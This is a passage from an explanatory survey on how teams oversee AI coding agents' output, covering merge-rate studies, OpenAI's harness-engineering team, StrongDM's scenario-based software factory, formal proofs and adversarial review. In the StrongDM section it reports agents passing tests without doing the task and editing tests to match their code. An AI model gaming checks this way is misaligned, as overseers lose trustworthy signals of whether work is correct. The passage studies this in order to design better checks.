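Some projects seem to choose which changes to review. Among projects that merged some of the agents' work without review, 69% of test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. Skipping review of tests seems a sensible way to save effort, since a faulty test does not directly harm users, but it is riskier when the agent also wrote the code being tested.

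### What a merge rate leaves out

Agents also review pull requests. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to compare merge rates for pull requests reviewed by agents and by people. They found that 45.20% of pull requests were merged when only review agents had commented (127 of 281), compared with 68.37% when only people had (804 of 1,176). They conclude that review agents cannot effectively replace people, though merge rates may not show how well agents review.

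The figures do not support such a strong conclusion, because the two groups of changes probably differed from the start. A review agent may comment on every change it receives, while maintainers tend to spend their time on changes they might want. Suppose maintainers merge 80% of the changes they want and 20% of those they don't, no matter who reviews them. If they wanted 80% of the human-reviewed changes and 42% of the agent-reviewed ones, they would merge 68% of the first group and 45% of the second, which are the observed rates, even though the reviewers had no effect.

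The "review agents" also include security scanners. GitHub's own scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests in the agent-only group that ended without a merge, more than any other tool. A scanner normally comments when it suspects a weakness, so the pull requests it commented on may have been worse to begin with. Chowdhury and colleagues also limited the comparison to pull requests that received only comments. They left out those with a formal approval or a formal request for changes, because no pull request reviewed only by agents had either. This excluded some of the clearest decisions that human reviewers made.

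The paper attributes many of the failures to unhelpful comments. In 60.2% of the 98 closed pull requests, at most 30% of the comments mentioned something like a crash, a security hole or a design problem. But the paper does not include the same analysis of comments on the 127 merged pull requests. If those comments were just as unhelpful, unhelpful comments can't explain why some changes failed and others didn't.

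Even a fair comparison of merge rates would be a poor test of review, because a good reviewer should reject some changes. If an agent submits ten changes and three are dangerous, a reviewer who approves only the seven safe ones has done better than one who approves all ten. A project may also turn down sound code because it doesn't need the feature or has already fixed the bug.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 717 closed agent pull requests that found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) traces the fixes that agents' pull requests needed after they were merged, which comes closer to measuring whether they should have been merged.

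All these studies cover public repositories, where an agent's identity is often visible (*Who Approved This?*, 2026). Inside a company, an agent can submit an approval that looks like a person's.

### Effort and fairness

Surveys can capture some of what the records miss. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. They asked about AI-authored pull requests in general, not those from particular agents or months. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

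Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. For a change that tidies code without altering what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's version and 19.7% an AI's. Tests may not fully check that such a change leaves the code's behavior the same. For security-sensitive code, only 8.4% were likely to accept a person's version and 5.4% an AI's. The questions about people's code always came first, and the questions about AI code put more stress on explanation, so the true gaps may be smaller.

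The main complaint about fairness concerned effort. One respondent wrote that the arrangement is unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues call the work left to the reviewer "reviewability debt". It builds up when a change lacks a clear purpose, evidence of testing or someone to look after it. Nearly two thirds of respondents said a vague AI-generated description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review.

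Most respondents did not want to reject newcomers for using AI. Only 12.6% would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unedited AI output, while 55.6% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. Respondents also gave more weight to how a newcomer answers feedback than to an active GitHub profile. This is reasonable because anyone can now generate a polished description, though a newcomer can also have an agent write the answers.

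These reviewers describe themselves as stricter than the records from 2025 suggest. Part of the reason may be how they were recruited. The researchers invited people who had posted review comments in projects with agents' pull requests, along with developers from other established projects and from LinkedIn. People who merge agents' work without commenting were less likely to be invited. Respondents may also overstate how careful they are.

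### Competing explanations

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to explain why studies of review keep reaching opposite conclusions. They sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit discussions about code review from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then built a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

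Many of the links involve review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change. Having more code to review pushes people to skim. Polished code also encourages skimming, because it looks safe, while distrust of AI makes people read more closely. Skimming also reinforces itself, because reviewers who skim learn less about the software and are then less able to review the next change well.

Practitioners disagree about whether fully automatic review makes code better or worse, and about whether stricter rules slow a team down. The model does not settle either dispute. In the model, the wait gets shorter when a person must read only risky changes and longer when a person must review every change.

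This theory is drawn from what people argue online, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. The sample includes material from companies promoting their products and perhaps text written by AI. The theory is still useful for working out what a study would need to measure. A quick merge with no comments could come from a skilled reviewer who saw at once that the change was sound, or from a tired one who had stopped checking. The tired reviewer should let more faults through, so researchers could start to tell the two apart by linking review records to faults found later.

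## OpenAI's product without hand-written code: people maintain the harness

In February 2026, OpenAI described a team that had stopped requiring anyone to read its agents' code. Its engineers spent their time on the harness instead, which Morris calls working on the loop. The main account is *Harness engineering* by Ryan Lopopolo (2026), the engineer who set the experiment's rules. He added detail, and a few contradictions, in talks and interviews over the following months.

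### Five months from an empty repository

The team began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Lopopolo had banned hand-written code, so Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the CI configuration, the documentation and the scripts that manage the repository. Three engineers gave Codex tasks at first, and the team later grew to seven. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests.

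The product was a desktop app with an AI agent for office work other than programming. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used it, some every day, and a group of outside testers tried it. According to *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, the repository has about 250,000 lines of Markdown, a simple text format, because a product made of agents contains many written instructions for them. The million lines may therefore include a good deal of prose.

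Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day but does not explain the calculation. For three engineers, 1,500 pull requests in five months is 4.6 each per working day (about 108 days) or 3.3 per calendar day (152 days). The reported average is consistent with these totals, since it matches the working-day rate for a team averaging about four engineers, which is plausible because the team was growing.

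Tessl's later account, *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), reports that output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT-5.2 to 70 with GPT-5.5. The 3.5 a week cannot be right, because even seven engineers would have merged only about 540 pull requests in five months at that rate. In an April interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo gave 3.5 per day for the end of December and five to ten per day for January. If the 70 a week is correct, output rose about fourfold, not twentyfold.

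The totals also show why the team did not try to read everything. The average pull request added about 670 lines, well over the 200 to 400 lines that the book on the Cisco study recommends reviewing at a time. To read all the new code, three engineers would each have had to read about 3,000 lines every working day.

### Guides, sensors and the parts of the harness

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, makes the same distinction as Morris between guides that steer the agent before it acts and sensors that check its work afterwards. A team that uses only guides never finds out whether its rules had any effect, while an agent checked only by sensors keeps making the same mistakes.

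Either kind can be computational or inferential. A computational check is an ordinary program, such as a test, that is fast and reliable enough to run on every change. An inferential check relies on a model's judgement. It costs more and its answers vary, but it can assess things that are hard to write as a fixed rule, such as whether a solution is needlessly complicated.

OpenAI's team guided Codex mainly through documentation. The team first put all its instructions in one large file that Codex read at the start of each task. The file took up too much of the text that a model can consider at once, and it soon filled with outdated rules that agents could not tell from current ones. The team cut it to about 100 lines that point to other documents, including design decisions, product specifications, plans in progress and a table that grades the quality of each part of the product.

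All these documents are in the repository, because Codex cannot see a decision that exists only in a chat thread or someone's memory. Automatic checks confirm that the documents are properly linked and up to date. A "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

Other rules concern the architecture. Each business area of the app has the same fixed layers, from the definitions of its data to its user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Functions that every area needs, such as sign-in, must enter through a single interface. Linters, programs that search source code for forbidden patterns without running it, reject code that breaks these rules. Codex also wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions the agent can use to fix the fault.

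Lopopolo says companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. This team needed it early because Codex copies whatever patterns it finds. Within its boundaries, the agents could choose their own methods. For example, Codex had to check the form of any data entering the app, but nobody told it which library to use.

As the agents' output grew, people could not test all of it by hand. So the team enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the app for each change, click through it, take screenshots and read its logs and response times. An engineer could ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure the startup time and keep trying. When fixing a bug, it could record one video of the failure and another of the repaired app, much like the evidence Grebenyuk asks for. Codex often worked on a single task for more than six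 hours, sometimes while the engineers slept.

Before a merge, Codex reviews its own change and asks other agents to review it too. Each reviewer specialises in an area such as security or reliability and works from the team's written standards. At first, the agent that wrote the code obeyed every comment, and some changes went through repeated rounds of review without being finished. According to Latent Space, the team then told the reviewers to favour merging and raise only the more serious faults, and let the agent that wrote the code reject or postpone comments. This got changes moving again, but that agent can now overrule a reviewer that is right. Lopopolo does not report how often that happened.

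Few other conditions block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often deals with it in a later run instead of holding up the change, and agents often merge their own pull requests. Lopopolo argues that when agents work much faster than people can pay attention, waiting sets the team back more than correcting mistakes does. Mistakes were easier to correct here because merged code did not immediately reach users. People still decided when to prepare a release and had to approve a smoke test (a quick check that the main functions work) before the app went out. A team whose merged code goes live within minutes would take a much larger risk with the same light rules.

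The last part of the harness deals with the gradual decline in code quality. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. They then wrote down a set of "golden principles", such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Codex now regularly scans the repository for violations and opens small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these in under a minute. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026) adds that the next scan takes account of people's approvals, rejections and comments. It also reports that an engineer on duty watched over the agents running on their own while the team was learning to trust them.

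### From an outage to an automatic check

Lopopolo's usual example of improving the harness is a missing timeout. A timeout sets how long a program waits for another service to answer before it gives up. Without one, a slow service can leave the program waiting indefinitely, and if enough requests pile up, the program may fail.

Suppose a network call without a timeout causes an outage, and an alert reaches the engineer on duty. The obvious repair is to add the timeout. In an April keynote, transcribed in YouTLDR's *Harness Engineering* (2026), Lopopolo admits to having made only that repair in the past. With the harness, Lopopolo tags Codex in the chat thread about the alert and asks it to add the timeout and change the team's reliability document to require one for every network call.

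The document is a guide, and an agent may fail to read it or lose track of it during a long task. The next step is to have the reliability reviewer enforce it. Every time an agent submits code, the reviewer reads the document and checks whether new network calls have a timeout and a retry (a second attempt if the first fails). The reviewer is an inferential sensor, so it will probably catch most omissions but may miss some.

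The final step is a linter rule that finds every use of "fetch", a standard JavaScript function for network requests, and fails if there is no timeout and retry around it. Lopopolo knew of no existing rule that did this, but an agent can write one, test it and correct all the existing calls in one go. From then on, the check catches a missing timeout or retry even if no person or agent remembers the outage.

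In a June talk, transcribed in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026), Lopopolo describes how the team responds to a fault. It starts with whatever takes the least human time, which may just mean discarding a bad result and rewording the request. If the fault is worth preventing, the team writes a rule, and it adds a reviewer or a linter only if the rule is not enough. Böckeler recommends running checks as early as possible because faults take less effort to fix then, but Lopopolo accepts later correction in many cases because the agents do the correcting and the team is short of engineers' attention.

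The linter can confirm that a timeout exists but not that its length makes sense. Retries can also do harm. If the refund service in the earlier online shop example pays a customer but responds too late, an automatic retry could pay the same customer twice. One of the Latent Space hosts similarly worried that a rule written after one incident will also apply in places nobody was thinking about. A reviewer agent can consider a reason for an exception, but someone has to write the exception into a linter. Either way, somebody has to understand the system well enough to choose the right rule.

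### What people still read

The accounts differ on how much code people read. In the February report, people can choose whether to review pull requests, and agents do almost all the reviewing. Latent Space advertised its April interview with the phrase "0% human review", but in the interview Lopopolo said that most human review now happened after the merge. Lopopolo also described glancing at a change before sending it on, and a newer workflow in which a person decides whether a finished pull request is fit to merge. The keynote that month again described human review as optional. ZenML's summary of a later interview again describes "zero human code reviews", but also mentions people reading complex plans and interface definitions before a merge.

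These statements are consistent if human review before merging was optional throughout and became uncommon. "Zero" would then mean that the team required no human review, although some people still did it. Lopopolo doesn't say what share of changes a person read.

Lopopolo compares reviewing code after the merge to leading an organisation of 500 engineers, where a leader reads a sample of the code to see which teams need help. This is similar to the "Go See" checks that Thoughtworks recommends. Reading a sample can show what the harness is missing, but reviewers will catch a particular bad change only if it happens to be in the sample.

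Lopopolo is stricter about plans, because anyone who approves an agent's plan without reading it may be approving instructions they do not want, and the agent will follow them. In the keynote, Lopopolo advises submitting an important plan as its own pull request and having a person read every line before work begins. Lopopolo usually works without a plan, however, expecting a good description of the task to be enough. People also decide what to build, turn users' complaints into requirements and judge the result, often from a video attached to the pull request.

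The engineers read so little of the code that they lost track of their own software. A teammate once replaced the tool that connected Codex to the running app, and Lopopolo used the replacement for about three weeks without noticing. The new tool worked, so the change did no harm. The team also holds a 45-minute meeting every day, largely to tell each other what has changed. With seven people, the meeting takes more than five hours of combined working time a day, and it provides some of the shared understanding that used to come from code review.

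The harness does spread knowledge in another way. Once a specialist writes down how to do something well, every agent can follow the instructions, whoever is directing it. Tessl reports that new engineers made the team faster within two weeks. But an engineer can benefit from a colleague's rule without learning the reason for it, and may then struggle to tell when the rule no longer fits.

An early failure shows why the team still needed people who could judge code. A designer wanted to try out a feature for scheduling the app's agents, and Codex built both the screens and the scheduler behind them. It put part of the scheduler in the user interface code, where it would have been hard to maintain, so the team reverted the change. Lopopolo blames the half-built harness, which did not yet contain the relevant rules. But an engineer had to recognise the misplaced code as a problem before anyone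 could write a rule against it. The team then agreed that the designer could build the visible part of a feature without the working code behind it, so that engineers could see whether users wanted the feature before building the rest.

### Whether the software does what it should

The measures in OpenAI's report all aim to keep the code orderly and easy to change. Six days after the report came out, Böckeler (2026) pointed out in *Harness Engineering* that it describes no verification that the product behaves correctly. In the online shop, the cancellation code could respect every boundary between layers, have a timeout on every call and still refund the wrong amount.

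The criticism is slightly too broad, because OpenAI's report does describe Codex operating the app to reproduce bugs and confirm fixes. But Lopopolo gives no measure of how well this worked, such as how often these checks caught wrong behaviour or how often users found it first.

In the April article, Böckeler calls behaviour "the elephant in the room" for harnesses in general. Teams that give agents a lot of freedom usually write a specification, check that the agents' own tests pass and do some manual testing. Böckeler thinks this relies too heavily on the agents' tests to justify less supervision. No sensor can check correctness if the person never said clearly what they wanted. A sensor that never reports a fault is also hard to interpret, since the code may be good or the sensor may be testing for the wrong things.

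Lopopolo's keynote described a partial remedy, though it did not answer Böckeler directly. An engineer with a good sense of the product wrote down its features, the main ways people use it and what a proper test plan should contain. Every user-visible change now needs such a plan, and a reviewer agent checks for the evidence the plan requires. Lopopolo also conceded that when the team first released the app, the agents were weak at smoke testing because they had no instructions or tools for downloading and trying the finished version.

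In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo described the documents, tests and reviewers as ways to record "non-functional requirements", which concern how well software is built and how reliably it runs rather than what it does. This supports Böckeler's reading of where most of the effort went.

### The claim of one tenth of the time

Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about one tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. He does not explain how the team made the estimate, and it depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken by hand, since no second team built the same product for comparison. Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half, the work went ten times slower than it would have by hand. If those six weeks were part of the five months, the team must have worked at almost 14 times hand speed for the rest of the period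 to average ten. This is possible, because Codex's models improved several times during the project.

The estimate compares using agents with writing code by hand, so it doesn't show how much time the team saved by making review optional. The report also gives no number of defects, incidents or reverted changes, so readers can't tell what the team lost by it. For human oversight, a comparison with a team that had the same agents and harness but also read every change would be more useful.

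OpenAI also sells Codex, and Lopopolo's team develops products for OpenAI's business customers. Böckeler noted that the company has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The engineers could also use the models without limit. Lopopolo recommends using a billion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) a day, which Latent Space estimates would cost roughly $2,000 to $3,000 at market prices. Saving engineers' time may therefore save much less money than it seems.

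Starting from an empty repository helped too, since the team could design the code around the agents. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment. Böckeler expects old, disorderly codebases to need a harness most and to be the hardest places to build one. Lopopolo says it is unknown whether even the architecture of OpenAI's product will stay coherent over several years.

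Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) published the team's next report in April, *En open source-spec för Codex-orkestrering* (the Swedish edition of an OpenAI post). They called the product an internal productivity tool and said the approach of writing no code by hand had worked. By then the engineers' main difficulty was switching between many Codex sessions. They built Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and leaves people to review the results. Some OpenAI teams merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. Like the earlier totals, this figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

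frantic.im's *Building Symphony* describes an informal test of how Symphony coped with a heavy load of tasks in a project that lacked a good engineering setup, so many agents were working without a proper harness. Symphony itself ran well, but the agents kept breaking each other's work and got stuck trying to resolve the conflicts. Although the test had no control group, it is better evidence that the harness matters than the estimate of one tenth, which does not separate the harness's effect from that of improving models.

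## StrongDM's software factory: nobody reads the code

Unlike OpenAI's engineers, who could still read their agents' code, a three-person team at StrongDM banned people from writing or reviewing code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). StrongDM's software controls who can get into a company's servers and databases. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, founded the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. They published their method, which they call a software factory, in February 2026.

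People still decide what to build. StrongDM says they define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints that matter, and agents then write and revise the code until it behaves as intended. StrongDM's *Factory*, the index to the team's site, adds that people make "systems-level" corrections. In Morris's terms, people here work mostly on the loop, except that models also judge most of the results.

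*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) is the best outside account, written by a software developer who visited the team in October 2025. The team was three months old and could already demonstrate its coding system, its copies of outside services and many simulated users trying out the software. Willison was struck that the software managed user permissions, since security software is what most people would be least willing to build from unread code. Willison saw the system run but did not test how well the resulting software worked.

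### Scenarios the coding agent cannot see

Without hand-written code, the team made little progress until it added tests, and these soon proved too weak. Agents sometimes pass tests without doing the task, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match its code. The team therefore began to write "scenarios", which describe from start to finish what a user is trying to do, and often stored them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that researchers keep out of a model's training so that they can check whether it has learned more than its training examples.

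In the online shop example, suppose the agent can read three tests, which check that a customer can cancel 10, 30 and 50 minutes after ordering. A function that always answers "yes" passes all three. If someone adds a test that requires the shop to refuse a cancellation after 70 minutes, the agent could write the one-hour rule properly. It could also add an exception for exactly 70 minutes or edit the test, and the test report would look the same in all three cases.

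Now suppose the team has four scenarios that the agent has never seen, in which customers try to cancel after 20 minutes, 55 minutes, 65 minutes and a day. The last two should be refused. The team runs each scenario 50 times with different orders. The function that always answers "yes" gives the right result in 100 of the 200 runs, or 50%, and so does the version with an exception for 70 minutes. Only code that follows the real rule can get close to 100%.

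StrongDM uses a measure it calls "satisfaction", which is the share of all runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A model judges the runs. The team uses a share instead of pass or fail because much of its software contains AI agents, which may behave differently each time.

Finding rare faults takes many runs. If a fault appears in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, the chance is about 10% with 100 runs and 95% with 3,000. StrongDM says it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. This calculation applies only to faults that the scenarios can trigger.

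The satisfaction figure also gives every failed run the same weight. A score of 99.5% could mean that one customer in 200 saw a confusing message or that one in 200 got a double refund, so someone has to look at the failures. If agents keep revising the code in response to failed runs, those runs also gradually reveal to them what the scenarios contain, and the team needs new scenarios for a fair check. McCarthy does not describe how the team handles this.

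### Copies of outside services

Software that manages permissions has to work with other companies' services, which limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat heavy testing as abuse. StrongDM's agents therefore built working imitations of six of these services: Okta (employee sign-in), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The team calls the collection its Digital Twin Universe.

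As Willison understood the method, the team gave an agent a service's full public documentation and had it build a small program that imitates the service's responses. Taylor later said the team aimed for full compatibility with the most popular code libraries for connecting to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour.

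These copies also let a team test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real service. The online shop could test against a copy of its payment provider that sends a refund but fails to confirm it, to see whether the shop refunds the customer twice. The comparison with the live service matters because agents write both the product and the copy. If they misread the documentation in the same way for both, the product will work with the copy but fail with the real service. The comparison also has to be repeated, since the real service can change.

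### The case for it and the price

Most of the effort in StrongDM's method goes into checking that the product does what users need, the area where Böckeler found OpenAI's account weakest. A team can rerun every scenario after each later change, whereas a reviewer normally reads a change only once. Someone who cannot program can also judge whether a scenario describes what customers want. Because human reviewers miss many serious faults, a team may lose less than it seems by not reading the code, provided it puts that effort into better scenarios.

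The method is expensive, however. McCarthy suggests a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has room to improve. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month per engineer, which would be $60,000 for the team of three. Willison finds the method much less interesting at that price, because it only makes sense for a company with very profitable products, and competitors can now copy new features in a few hours. Willison manages with a $200-a-month subscription, but without running simulated testers around the clock.

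McCarthy's benchmark measures spending, which is weak evidence of the software's quality. The account gives no figures for defects or production incidents, and no comparison with a team that reads its code. Outsiders can inspect some of the results, since the team has published cxdb, about 32,000 lines of code for storing agents' conversations and tool outputs. It also released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, as three detailed specification documents with no code. Users are meant to have their own agents build it.

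### What scenarios can miss

Scenarios cannot check a requirement that nobody thought to state. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) describes an agent that has to add GitHub as a sign-in option. The screen has room for only three options, so the agent removes an existing one that customers wanted. The new option works and the tests pass. A scenario would catch this only if it had a customer sign in with the removed option.

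A model acting as judge may not help. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so both models may miss the same error. This is less of a problem for plain failures, because the judge can compare what happened with what the customer wanted, but more of one when the scenario is vague. If the scenario requires only that the customer "gets a refund", both models may miss that the refund leaves out the delivery charge.

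The gap is worse for security, because attackers look for uses that nobody planned. The shop's cancellation code could score 100% on all four scenarios and still let any customer cancel anyone else's order, because each simulated customer cancels only their own. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), "logic bugs", in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Models can search for such bugs, and a factory could add that search to its tests. A person reading the code might also notice that it never checks whose order is being cancelled, though the experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that many would not.

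According to Stanford Law School's article, it is unclear who should pay if a fault harms a customer: the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Customers would also struggle to judge the risk before buying, because there is no industry standard for an acceptable satisfaction score. Sellers can still disclaim liability with the same contract terms they used when people reviewed the code. A confident seller could instead offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction scores or the range of its scenarios, as suggested in the article, but nobody had done so by February 2026, partly because insurers had no way to price the risk.

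The article's last objection is that when the software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Agents can do most repairs, so this matters mainly when they get stuck, and there is some evidence that they do. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a fully automated factory for about four months with nobody looking at the code, and that this led to a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to track down. This is one team's experience, and HumanLayer builds factories for others to use.

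### Keeping some of the lights on

Osmani calls a factory like StrongDM's "dark", after manufacturing plants where robots work with the lights off, and argues for "lit" ones. In a lit factory, agents still do most of the building, but people read the code wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. Osmani's main worry is "comprehension debt", the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands. Tests do not show this gap, so a team may discover it only when it needs to make a difficult change.

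Osmani ran into a small version of the problem after merging a feature for marking favourites that Claude had built and that had passed its tests. When the icon needed a small correction a few days later, Osmani could not explain how the feature worked and had to go through it step by step. Going through a favourites button this way takes an afternoon at most, but having to do the same with a permissions system could prolong a security incident.

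Under Osmani's rule, people may leave agents' code unread only where a check takes little effort, runs often and is hard to fake. Horthy's example is a nightly job that fixes one known bad pattern in the code and opens one small pull request. People should keep reading changes to sign-in, billing and the public interfaces that other companies' software depends on. By this standard, people would also read the code for StrongDM's permissions software.

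Osmani also wants people to do more of their reading before the agent starts. A two-hundred-line plan takes much less time to read than two thousand lines of code, and rejecting a bad design at that stage wastes no work. Lopopolo's advice on plans is similar and has the same limit. The agent may depart from the plan, so Osmani still reads some of the finished code.

The checks in a lit factory can slow work down. In Osmani's demonstration with a film app, a simple search feature passed every check the first time and took 7 minutes. A favourites feature took 56 minutes, including two rejections and a pause for a human decision. The checks caught real problems, but part of the time went on overhead. Nobody has run the same project through both a dark and a lit factory, so whether the extra reading is worth the delay remains a matter of judgement.

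### StrongDM since February 2026

Delinea, which sells software for managing access to company systems, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March, less than a month after StrongDM published the method (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). The announcement is about StrongDM's access controls and does not mention the factory. Existing customers can keep using the product as before, according to Delinea's *StrongDM*.

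Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea that uses StrongDM's technology. When an agent reaches a risky step, such as releasing software, a person has to approve it with a physical key before the work can continue. The companies offer it for "AI Software Factories", among other uses. The product also uses StrongDM ID, which gives agents identities linked to a responsible person. The factory team lists StrongDM ID among its own products, so software from a team that banned human code review now helps other companies prove that a human approved a release. This is compatible with the ban, because approving a release with a key doesn't show that the person read the code.

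The method has spread further than the team's products. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* applies StrongDM's two rules to replacing companies' old systems, a service Mechanical Orchard sells. The method may suit this work better than most, because the old system already shows what the new one should do.

### Proof as a substitute for reading

Scenarios can only sample what software does, whereas formal verification can cover every permitted input. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do, and a person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

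Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argues that AI models are well suited to writing such proofs, because a checker will reject any nonsense and the model can try again. The obstacle used to be that these proofs took experts years to write.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, showed that models can now do this work on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of unusual inputs (fuzzing).

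The researchers started with the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz already used to feed inputs to each library and automatically turned them into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test tries many inputs and watches for a crash, while the specification requires that no input under 64 megabytes can cause one. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, more than any person could read. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in the widely used library libexpat.

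The proofs apply to the compiled code that the processor runs, so they do not depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly, though they do depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. They cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries, and only on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most servers (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The security firm Zellic has since published a similar proof for a whole x86 program (Leip, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

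A program that has been proved correct can still fail in code the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib verified in the language Lean, and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover. The specification can also be wrong. In its *Cryspen Series* (2026), Symbolic Software, which is in a public dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, reports such an error in Cryspen's version of a new encryption standard. By its account, the formal specification had computed something different from the standard since August 2024, and Cryspen had told the checker to assume that the code matched the specification, so the checker did not detect the mismatch.

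These are reasons to state exactly what a proof covers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Even if the shop proved that its cancellation code never crashes, the code could still refund the wrong amount. The shop could prove that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid, which would rule out double refunds more firmly than any number of scenarios. But someone would have to think of that property first, and they could get a property wrong. For example, a rule that lets only the customer who placed an order cancel it would close the security hole, but it would also stop customer service from cancelling an order for someone who phones in.

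Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. Some requirements may never fit into a proof. Keles points out there is no formula for a good user interface, so a team would still need people or scenarios to check whether customers understand the cancel button.

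Anthropic and Theorem could avoid much of this difficulty because almost everyone agrees that a library should not crash, and the test programs already existed. OpenNET reports that in the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows its published standard. That is a much stronger result than showing it does not crash, and it was possible because the standard already described in detail what zlib should do. Most new products start without such a document, so a team that wants to replace code review with proofs would first have to write one and have people check it carefully.

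## Adversarial review: agents that try to fault another agent's code

Few products have a specification precise enough to prove code against, so teams that stop reading their agents' code usually have other agents review it. OpenAI's team did this, and review by agents alone is also common on GitHub. In adversarial review, an agent has instructions to find faults in another agent's change. How much a person can leave to such a reviewer depends on whether it finds the faults the coding agent missed.

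### Why an agent misses its own mistakes

Language models often leave an error in their own answer when they would correct the same error in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and puts it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which is roughly the share of errors that the model corrects when they come from outside but not when they are its own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the average across 14 open models was 64.5% and that adding the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. So the models could often recognise the error but did not check for it unprompted. These tests used mostly mathematics problems, not code.

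Coding agents can run their code to check it, but they usually write the tests themselves. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from the previous one. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A request failed about twice as often when the code it built on contained an unnoticed mistake.

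Developers have tried four remedies, often together. They give the reviewer a fresh context, so it does not see the conversation in which the first agent settled on its solution. They review with a different model, which may have different weaknesses. They tell the reviewer to look for faults instead of asking it whether the work is finished. They also require it to cite the code or test result behind each objection.

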